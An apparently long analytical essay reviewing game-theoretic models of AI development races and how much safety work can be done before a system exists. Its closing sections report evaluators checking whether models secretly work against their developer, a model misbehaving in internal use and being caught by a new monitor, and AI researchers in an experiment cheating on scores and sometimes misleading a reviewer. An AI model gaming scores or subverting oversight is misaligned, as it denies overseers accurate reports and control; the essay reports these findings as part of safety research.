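The money that safe developers pay doesn't appear in either threshold because it is tiny compared with the prize, but it matters in long races. In one example, the prize is 10,000 and each round brings a benefit of 4. Spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, so speed matters most. Spread over a million rounds, it is worth 0.01 a round, so developers care mostly about the benefit they get each round. With a 60% risk of a setback, reckless developers dominate the short race and safe ones dominate the long one.

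Below the lower threshold, Han and colleagues say that recklessness is better for social welfare and that regulation could do harm. But they measure welfare by the developers' payoffs, and a developer that has a setback loses only its winnings. A 30% chance of losing an investment is very different from the same chance of a disaster for everyone. They report that their results hold when the racers share the setback, but this still leaves out everyone who isn't racing.

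This model is closer to Bostrom's performance penalty condition than to his late safety work condition, because a safe developer is slower in every round. The delays add up, as they do for a developer that can't start its next model until testing is over. The model doesn't include a single block of safety work at the end.

### When disaster is worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster can be no worse than the victory of a hated rival. A government that values survival above supremacy would disagree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, drops this assumption. It models two countries that each choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work.

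A safe win is worth 1 to a country and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* represents enmity. A disaster costs both countries *C*, which can be larger than 1. The chance of disaster is 15% if a racing country wins, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing country wins. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's score against a rival that pauses. Luck also matters, about as much in the main example as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model at *m* = 10.

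For two equally capable countries with *W* = 1, the formulas give three outcomes.

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race, whatever they expect the other to do.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, both pause, and either would do so even if the other raced.

A country would therefore stop alone only if a disaster were almost nine times as bad as winning is good, but it would keep to a mutual pause that it trusted even if the disaster were only about twice as bad. Less enmity lowers both thresholds. At *W* = 0.7, they are about 5.9 for stopping alone and 0.8 for keeping to a mutual pause.

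A large lead can also be enough to make a country pause. A country that is 0.3 ahead pauses at any value of *C*, since it still has an 82% chance of beating a racing rival. The rival keeps racing unless *C* is above about 3.9. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with the same advantage could accept a 70% chance of disaster. The results differ because a rival can gain up to a full point by being reckless in their model, but only 0.15 here.

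The luck in Roussel and colleagues' model is uncertainty about which of two countries wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one country always wins. They also assume that a pause brings complete safety, which is optimistic. They argue that the perceived value of *C* is rising, and cite open letters, polls and new government safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't show what value a government would give *C*.

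In the model, a pause is a penalty of 0.15 on the country's score, although it sounds like Bostrom's first condition. Countries choose once, at the start, and can't decide to pause after seeing how much progress they have made. The paper lists this as a limitation.

### Joining a race that isn't worth winning

Most of these models take the set of competitors as given. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied the effect of having more firms. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and doom becomes more likely if AGI arrives.

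They also found that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that achieves it, but the firms race anyway. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

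Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a safe win is worth 20 to a firm, a disaster is worth −100, and there is a 20% chance of disaster whoever wins. A firm that could decide alone whether anyone builds AGI would choose not to, because building it has an expected value of 16 − 20 = −4. Now suppose ten rivals will go ahead regardless. The firm's expected value is −20 if it stays out and about −18.5 if it joins with a one-in-eleven chance of winning, so joining is better.

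That reasoning works only if the firm's entry adds little to the danger. In the example, the firm should stay out if joining would raise the chance of disaster by more than about 1.4 percentage points. A large developer whose presence makes ten others hurry could easily raise it by more than that.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can reduce risk when there are few firms, because each spends some of them on safety, but they increase risk when there are many. A firm that can credibly commit to going more slowly may also get its rivals to slow down.

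Safety work here takes money and staff, which Bostrom's two conditions don't cover. Because resources are limited, using them for safety delays the developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the reasons for such a race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the wish to arrive first. Even a firm that wanted only to arrive safely would go faster than is good for everyone else if it was impatient or ignored the harm to others.

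Late safety work in the strict sense belongs to a different group of models, which cover when to start using a technology that already exists. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky version unless it catches up with the leader. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, but that a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' mistakes.

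### Is racing in a racer's own interest?

Eleven years after her first objection, Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates two claims that people tend to conflate: that developers are going fast, and that going fast is the best selfish choice. Chess champions might play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They would have a bad strategy, and their effort wouldn't make the event a chess tournament.

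Grace's main analogy for AI development is cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities do this is a poor reason to want the biggest horse in your own square. Grace thinks it matters whether AI development is really a race, because people use the supposed race to justify putting others at risk and giving up on coordination.

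The models support her general point. Even in Armstrong and colleagues' race, a leader with a large enough advantage, or low enough enmity toward its rivals, chooses complete safety. So the fact that developers rush doesn't prove that their interests require it. That depends on who an unsafe AI would harm, how much developers mind losing, and what they believe about the risk.

In Han and colleagues' main model, skipping safety spreads at disaster risks of up to 78%, even though a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. One reason is that a safe developer gets nothing even when its reckless rival fails, so it can't win by waiting for that to happen. If any surviving developer could still collect the prize, the threshold would fall to about 59%.

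If the soldiers attack every city, holding back is less useful, because a rival's horse is as dangerous as your own. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay that builds on Grace's argument, works through this case for two equal sides. Say that winning is worth 1, a disaster costs *C*, and the winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*. If both sides pause, nothing happens and each gets 0. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*) − *qC*, so each side prefers to pause along with the other if

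*q* > 1/(1 + *C*).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of disaster. Below it, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side builds regardless of what the other does, even though both would prefer that nobody built. Above it, the race is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help and otherwise settle for rabbits. A mutual pause is then stable if each side trusts the other to keep to it.

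Shared harm makes stopping together more attractive, even though it weakens a developer's case for stopping alone. If one side is going to build, the risk of disaster is the same whether or not the other builds, so the other does better by building too and having a chance to win. Trust is therefore essential. Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a similar result with a model in which investors choose when to act, and rational players race even when the race has a negative value for them.

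Enmity has no effect on the essay's threshold, because nobody loses to a rival if both sides stop for good. It matters a great deal in Roussel and colleagues' model, because one country still wins after a mutual pause. So a developer that fears a rival's victory should find a permanent stop easier to accept than a temporary one.

In most of the models, all developers agree on the risk. Suppose instead that two developers both think a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, but one thinks the risk is 5% and the other thinks it is 20%. The optimist builds regardless of what its rival does. The pessimist would pause if its rival did too, but it builds because it expects the optimist to build. One optimist among the leading developers is enough to start the race, much as one reckless developer is in Bostrom's argument.

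According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more. That would be roughly at or above the threshold if they thought disaster was nine times as bad as winning is good. A reader replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing may put an unusually high value on getting it soon. For someone who thinks disaster is only three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 25%.

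## Would rivals slow down together while safety catches up?

In the one-shot race models, developers choose once how careful to be, and then somebody wins. These models fit late safety work badly because a developer whose system isn't safe yet has to keep deciding whether to wait while its rivals watch. Some other models let developers wait and respond to each other. In a few of them, firms that care only about profit will wait together even though neither would wait alone.

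### A race against a rising threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Disaster cannot strike while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) tends to grow with the firm's distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

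A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both race, both profits grow at α − β. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed *g*, profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no risk. With a discount rate *r*, pacing together is worth

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

times current profit. Racing together is worth

*R* = 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)),

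where λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising hazard the firms really face. Pacing pays at least as well when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down.

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = ½ and an effective hazard of 0.9. The unit of time is arbitrary, so take it to be ten years. A firm's own full-speed progress then raises its profit by 20% a year, its rival's lowers it by 10%, and the discount rate is 30%. If the firms race, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 3.2 percentage points a year, so the chance of disaster is 33% within five years and 80% within ten. Because the firms discount the future heavily, this rising hazard reduces the value of racing only as much as a constant hazard of 9% a year would. Racing is worth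 3.45 years of current profit and pacing is worth 4, so both firms would rather pace.

### Why slowing alone is harder

When both firms in the example slow to half speed, each gives up 10% a year of growth from its own progress but escapes 5% a year of damage from its rival's. The net cost is 5%. A firm that slows alone gives up the same 10% and escapes nothing. That difference produces three regions:

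- Below an effective hazard of 5% a year, or (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing can last. Either firm would do better by abandoning a joint slowdown, whatever its rival did in reply.
- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 10%, or (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last but a race at full speed can't, because a firm that was ahead would gain by slowing even beside a rival that didn't.

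The example, at 9%, is in the middle region. Suppose one firm is exactly on the threshold and ahead of its rival by a year of full-speed work. If it slows to the pace of safety, the rival catches up after two years. Slowing is better for the leader than racing all along only if the rival then slows too. Racing all along is worth 3.45 years of current profit to the leader, while slowing is worth 3.70 if the rival also slows and 3.40 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing.

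The leader gives up its whole lead in this kind of cooperation, which was Bostrom's worry about pausing. But here the follower races only until it draws level, then becomes careful because it has as much to lose as the leader. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat that both firms will race forever if either deviates can keep them both pacing.

### How long would they wait?

In the model, Bostrom's six months of late control work can be a pause by two tied firms that are above the threshold and must wait for safety to catch up. Existing systems stay dangerous during the pause, so waiting adds risk as well as reducing growth.

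Suppose the hazard is a constant 9% a year anywhere above the threshold, with the other numbers unchanged. A pause of *T* years followed by pacing is then worth

1/(*r* + λ) + e^(−(*r* + λ)*T*) × (*P* − 1/(*r* + λ)).

This falls to the value of racing when *T* is about 15 months. The two firms would wait through Bostrom's six months, but they would race if safety were two years behind. If a paused system posed no danger, for instance because its developer could store it securely, they would wait for almost six years. The security of an idle model could therefore matter as much as the length of the late safety work.

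### Faster safety work

When the threshold moves faster, firms that pace themselves to it give up less growth. Racing also becomes less dangerous, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect outweighs the second, so faster safety progress favours pacing. In the example with the rising hazard, racing stops being self-sustaining once safety advances at about two-thirds of full speed.

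Faster progress doesn't always stop firms from racing. In the example, each year of full-speed progress beyond the threshold adds 6.4 percentage points to the yearly hazard. If it added less than 4 points, racing could continue at any safety speed below the firms' own maximum, because each firm would still expect the other to race and the danger would grow too slowly to make slowing alone worthwhile.

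### Progress that rivals can't see

A firm that promises to pace might race in secret. In another version of the model, rivals see a firm's capability only when it deploys a system, after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can then race for the length of the lag before its rival notices, and the rival responds too late to erase the cheater's lead.

How much secrecy cooperation can survive depends on the hazard. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, pacing breaks down at lags longer than these:

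| Hazard while racing | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 5 months |
| 6% a year | 10.5 months |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | No limit |

In this example, holding a model back for a few months would end cooperation only if the hazard were barely high enough to sustain cooperation in the first place. But this version assumes that hidden systems earn nothing and endanger nobody until deployment. A developer that uses an unreleased model in its own research gets some of the benefit and creates some of the danger immediately, so the table probably understates the harm from secrecy.

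### If stopping is permanent

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had already examined a starker choice, in which each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. Only development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how long they race. Suppose a firm's own progress adds 50% a year to its profit, while the hazard starts at 10% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. After four years the hazard reaches 50%, and a firm whose rival has stopped no longer gains by continuing. Either firm can then end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and stop too, so neither goes further in any equilibrium. They still race for longer than is good for them. If each firm's progress also lowers the other's profit by 25% a year,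 both would prefer to stop together after 2.3 years, when the hazard reaches 25%.

A firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices. If firms are slow enough to notice, racing forever can be an equilibrium, even though disaster is then certain. In the paper's example, the hazard is a constant 100% a year, the profit rates are as above and the discount rate is 10%. Racing forever is worth 1.2 years of current profit, while stopping together is worth ten. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, or more than six years if the hazard is 55%. If real firms failed to stop under conditions like these, slow detection would be an unlikely reason.

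Distrust is a more plausible one. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. The worst outcome for a firm is to stop while such a rival continues, because it loses ground and the disaster happens anyway. With the 100% hazard and an average detection lag of two years, all equilibria are endless races if each firm thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be reasonable, meaning willing to stop. At a hazard of 55%, endless racing remains possible until that probability reaches 44%. Two reasonable firms can race to disaster if each expects the other never to stop, since neither then stops and shows the other that it was wrong.

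Quicker detection can make things worse, because a firm that had planned to stop at an agreed moment may be tempted to carry on until it has proof that its rival stopped. In the 100% example, with each firm about 8% confident that its rival is reasonable, an immediate joint stop is possible if news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the joint stop is no longer possible and the firms race forever. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

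### Waiting, or launching something weaker

*Safety Not Guaranteed* combines both of Bostrom's conditions in one game. Two states learn about a dangerous technology in three steps, and at the third step they can use it without risk. Before then, a state can wait, launch the most capable version it knows how to build, or launch a weaker version it understands better. Waiting represents late safety work, and the weaker version carries a performance penalty.

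In one of the draft's examples, a state at the second step can launch a weaker version with a 45% chance of winning, a 5% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. The full version has a 95% chance of ending in victory or disaster and only a 5% chance of achieving nothing.

Say that a disaster costs each state 1 and losing costs *e*, their enmity. If two equally advanced states both wait until the technology is safe, each loses half the time, at an average cost of *e*/2. Launching the weaker version early gives a state a chance *q* of settling the race before its rival can act, at a risk *d* of disaster. Neither state is tempted to do so if

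*eq* ≤ 2*d*.

With *q* = 50% and *d* = 5%, mutual waiting requires enmity of 0.2 or less. It is fragile here because a launch can end the race before the other state can respond.

At an enmity of 0.3, the two states no longer wait but choose between the weaker version and the full one. If the full version has a 22% chance of causing disaster, they can settle on the weaker one, and the overall chance of disaster in the game is about 9%. If engineers reduce the full version's risk to 18%, both states switch to it and the overall chance rises to about 19%. So a state might accept a performance penalty only while the alternative seems dangerous enough, and a modest safety improvement can lead both states to adopt the full version while it is still dangerous. Lower enmity never increases the risk in the safest equilibrium.

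In the game, a tie can also be safer than a gap. A state that is behind, hates losing and has a technology that might just work will gamble on it. If it catches up, it can instead launch an equally capable version that it understands better. This case and the follower that becomes careful in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* are reasons to doubt that a close race is always more dangerous.

### If the rival is about to launch anyway

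Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that the size of a shared disaster doesn't deter racers at all. (The model dates from December 2025.) Two states compete to deploy AGI worth *V*, at a cost *I*. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both suffer a loss *D*. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the follower expects −(1 − π)*D*. Leading is better whenever π*V* > *I*. The disaster has dropped out because it hits both states equally.

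With π = 80%, *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, a state deploys as soon as *V* exceeds 12.5, even though deployment isn't worth the risk until *V* exceeds 262.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

The pressure to go first grows if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. A state that puts its own chance of success at 85% and its rival's at 80% sees an extra benefit of 50 from going first, which is five times the cost of deployment. With these beliefs, a worse potential disaster gives the state more reason to hurry.

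The algebra is sound, but it makes the strong assumption that if one state holds back, the other deploys at the same moment. More research time raises π in Tan's formula for safety, but the comparison fixes the launch date, so it leaves out the benefit of launching later. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, holding back can persuade a rival to hold back as well. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found stable cooperation when the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage, but replies that their result applies to the time before a race has begun. That distinction seems fair, but there is still room to wait during a race if both sides have months to observe each other, so the suicide region describes the last few days of a race better than the last few years.

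### How much time does competition cost?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the size of the racing effect by modeling three labs as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research continues throughout, and a year of it at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. Extra time for safety research is therefore valuable, as in Bostrom's first condition.

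| Who slows down | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, as much as suits them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab acting alone reduces risk about a quarter as much as a common rule does. Its rivals slow down only a little. A racing lab bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds for the industry, and each month it gains improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces hazard by 33 times as much as the three labs would require if they acted together.

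The paper presents these figures as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The author assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8%, but competition for the prize explains an average of 44% of the difference instead of 65%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes labs choose the assumed speed.

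### What if safety needs more than time?

Stopping helps in *Racing to Ruin* because it ends the risk, whereas in most of the other models waiting helps because safety improves with time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threshold rises even if both firms are idle. If it didn't, two firms above it would have no reason to wait. In the example with a constant 9% hazard, a permanent pause is worth 2.6 years of current profit, compared with 3.45 for racing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, waiting also doesn't help without safety learning, because each extra month only adds exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

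Safety work needs people, compute and access to the system, and someone has to pay for them. If the results help everyone, each firm may prefer to let its rival do the work. A pause could also slow safety progress as well as capability progress if researchers can learn only from more capable systems. The models leave out both problems. They apply best when a developer has already finished the system and knows which tests and fixes remain.

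The firms are also assumed to know the hazard and agree on it. In the example, racing is certain at an effective hazard of 4%, and the leader would slow down alone at 11%, but nobody can measure the real hazard to within seven percentage points. Here too, one optimistic firm can be enough to start a race. The threshold is just as uncertain, so a firm could speed up and sincerely claim to be on the safe side of it.

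Adding firms has mixed effects. Suppose a third firm joined the example, and its progress hurt the others' profits as much as theirs hurt each other's. If all three raced, their profits wouldn't grow, so slowing together would cost them nothing. But slowing alone would still cost a firm 10% a year, so firms could keep racing at hazards as high as before, and each would have to trust two rivals instead of one. If the three-lab scenario is changed to have two labs racing, the chance of catastrophe is 53%, and with four it is 81%.

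Finally, a disaster in these models hits every competitor, so a profit-maximising firm fears its rival's recklessness as much as its own. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down while safety catches up if they also cared about harm to the public. Conversely, firms have less reason to slow down if a disaster would hurt the public but leave the industry in business. I think this is a bigger concern in practice than in theory, because many disasters would be of that kind.

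Firms give little weight to disasters that would not end their profits. If only a third of possible disasters would do so, a 9% yearly risk to everyone else would be a 3% yearly risk to the firms, and racing would be the only outcome in the example.

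## How much safety work has to wait until the system is built?

Bostrom's first condition holds only if developers can't finish some necessary safety work early. Most kinds of safety work have both an early part and a late part. For instance, researchers can write a test for a future model years ahead, but they can't run it until engineers have trained that model.

| Kind of work | In advance | During training | Once the system works |
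|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of how AI systems form goals | Nearly all of it | Little | Checking that the theory fits |
| Methods tried on earlier models | Inventing and testing them | Applying them | Checking that they still work |
| Filtering of training data | Building the filter | Running it before the model learns from the data | Too late without retraining |
| Safety training | Collecting examples | Nearly all of it | Repairing faults that testers find |
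| Dangerous-capability tests | Writing the tests | Testing unfinished versions | Final measurements |
| Audits | Building tools, rehearsing | Inspecting training records | Examining the finished model |
| Safeguards | Writing general software | Monitoring the training itself | Fitting them to the model's habits |

Filtering the training data has the earliest deadline. A developer that wants to keep instructions for making pathogens out of a model has to remove them from the data before pretraining. If it changes its mind afterward, it has to repeat a very expensive training run or suppress the knowledge some other way. Filtering may affect the model's performance, but it can't add a delay between training and release.

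The evaluation organisation METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies typically call for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, during training, before deployment and after it. Developers can reuse many of these tests, but not indefinitely. OpenAI explains in *How we measure alignment* that more capable models are better at spotting the artificial details that reveal a test. A setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may look obviously fake to the next, so staff have to keep rebuilding their tests for new models.

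Audits come later still, though some of the work can begin before a model is finished. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team can start with training records and unfinished versions of models. But it will also assess the claim that the models have not tried to subvert the company's control during internal use, which nobody can check until employees have used them. Another evaluator, Goodfire, will analyse models during training, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

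Safeguards often depend on what a model has already done. When one of OpenAI's models misbehaved during long sessions of internal use, the company built a new monitor and replayed some of those sessions under it. OpenAI reported that the monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions and that the ones it missed were minor. Engineers could have written most of the software in advance, but they couldn't have collected examples of the misbehavior before the model produced them.

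### What carries over to the next model

A language model's behaviour comes out of training rather than being written line by line, so engineers find out how the model behaves by testing it. They can't always find a serious fault early by testing a weaker model, because the weaker model may not have it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new at the frontier or were too minor in earlier models to be worth measuring.

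Weaker models can also be harder to study. One commenter on a LessWrong post about safety research gave image-recognition networks as an example. People can mostly make sense of the patterns that large networks learn from varied photographs, but not the patterns that small networks learn from handwritten digits. Researchers who had only the small networks might have concluded that studying these patterns was hopeless.

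Still, many safety methods carry over to the next model, so developers don't have to redo that work late. Reusing data and code cut OpenAI's early post-training from nine months to three, and a similar proportional saving would cut six months of late safety work to two.

Chen and colleagues found that training methods developed on small models also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging for developers who hope to work out their methods on cheaper models first, but a new generation of models can differ from the last in more than size. It may be trained on different data, or work alone for days when the previous generation only answered single questions.

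A developer therefore has to check that an old method still works, and this check is also late work. Checking should usually be much quicker than inventing a method. But if the check fails, the developer has a finished system and no way to make it safe, which is the position Bostrom worried about.

### Work that more people can't speed up

Late safety work doesn't always take long, because some of it can be split among teams. Suppose the final stage consists of two months of observation, followed by work that would take one team four months but that several teams could share. The whole stage would take one team six months, four teams three months, and a hundred teams slightly more than two. A rich developer could avoid most of the delay by paying for more teams, but it would still have to wait two months for the observation.

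Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may show up only when a model works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. With enough chips, researchers could do those runs in parallel, but each would still take days, and each attempted repair would need another round of runs.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the work that takes a fixed time is mostly of a different kind, and that it has to be done before AGI is built. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of those into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many researchers join. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Research that brings AGI forward by two years would be fatal, even if it completed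 all 900 person-years of parallel work, because 24 years is too short to finish the 25-year pieces.

Soares's numbers are invented, but he also describes the work he has in mind. He says that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is slow, and in the worst case has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory. Observing how existing systems behave is easier to divide among many people. His clearest example of work that can be divided is studying the first artificial mind once it exists. A large enough group might be able to do this together, although he doubts it would succeed in practice.

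On this view, extra people can speed up the safety work that has to come late, but not the theory that has to be ready by then. A developer without the theory would gain little from a six-month pause at the end, because it would have plenty of data about its system but wouldn't know what to look for.

Readers objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal when more people work on it, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Readers also objected that a complete theory may be unnecessary. If practical methods are good enough for today's systems, those systems can help develop methods for the next ones, and safety could stay ahead without a complete theory. This works only if each set of methods is ready before the AI that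 needs it.

### The case for moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers access to the real system much more important. He divides the future into the time before AGI is technically ready to deploy and any deliberate pause after that. In the first period, safety researchers don't yet have the system that will matter most. They can study its predecessors and develop theories, but they don't know its exact design, which limits what they can test.

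Once the system exists, researchers can probe it, run it under controlled conditions, adjust it and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the result a "safety windfall". He assumes that safety progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then back to its earlier pace for several years as researchers run out of tractable problems. After that it becomes very slow.

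Waiting has a cost in his models because people go on dying of disease and old age. In the simplest one, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 1 in 40 a year before superintelligence and *m*₁ of 1 in 1,400 a year after a successful launch. A failed launch kills everyone. If safety work reduces the risk of failure at a continuous rate *r*, life expectancy is highest when the launch happens at a risk of

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

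Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If safety work halves it each year, this formula gives a wait of 2.6 years. If safety work cuts it by 90% a year, the wait is 15 months because the job is done sooner. At 10% a year, progress is too slow to justify waiting more than eight months, and at 1% the best choice is to launch at once.

The same formula shows why Bostrom favours a short pause at the end. At a risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 9% a year. At 10%, it has to cut the risk by about 20% a year, and at 5%, by about 37%. Suppose a finished system has a 20% risk, the first three months of work halve it, and the next year halves it again. If progress then drops to 10% a year, the best time to launch is after those 15 months, at a risk of 5%. Fifteen months of work before the system existed, cutting the risk by 10% a year, would have reduced it only from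 20% to 17.5%.

In some of Bostrom's scenarios, it is worth speeding up the first period to reach the productive one sooner, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models a developer that doesn't know how risky its system is and learns from repeated tests. The developer's best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. For most starting levels of risk, this means launching within a year or two. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

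The pauses he recommends last months or a few years, but he puts current developers' leads at only a few months and says it is unclear who is ahead. He finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to pause until it has used up its own lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. In a close race, two equally advanced projects would have to suspend their large training runs together, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the data centres were idle. Pausing too early could make this harder, because people who thought the first pause was pointless would be less willing to accept another.

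Bostrom presents the windfall as plausible but has no measurements of it. His case for a late pause follows fairly directly from the phases he assumes and the lengths he gives them. He also counts only the interests of people alive now. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside the goal of minimising existential risk, and that anyone choosing a date would have to consider other factors. Someone who cared mainly about future generations would accept a much longer wait for a small reduction in risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

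The disagreement with Soares is more about the first period than the pause. If safety depends on slow theoretical work, hurrying through that period leaves too little time for it, and no windfall can replace the lost time. But researchers may mainly need a real system to experiment on, in which case a few months with the finished one may achieve more than years of theory beforehand. Both views could be partly right, and then the late pause is valuable only to a developer whose theory is ready.

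### How much of it could AI do?

AI might do the late safety work so quickly that the delay hardly matters. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this idea in August 2026 on ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Two of the study's three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic makes the models that did the research.

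For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method and spent about half an hour training a small open-weight model on a single chip. It then received a score, shared it with the others and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed. It combined results from three to five benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve on even one of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they banned copying answers from a stronger model.

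The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also beat the untrained models on benchmarks that the AI researchers had never seen, and in nearly all of the longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven faults the humans worked on, the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans. But the humans couldn't see a score and try again, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. For that reason, Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct.

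Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of a developer with a nearly finished system. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could only write training data, not invent methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit. The released version of Opus, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%.

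Almost nobody would lose the lead because of a 60-hour delay. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only the ten faults. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last after heavy further training on other tasks. They also had a monitor look for cheating, which it found in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most cases were harmless attempts to get a lucky score by resubmitting the same model, but a few involved misleading the reviewer.

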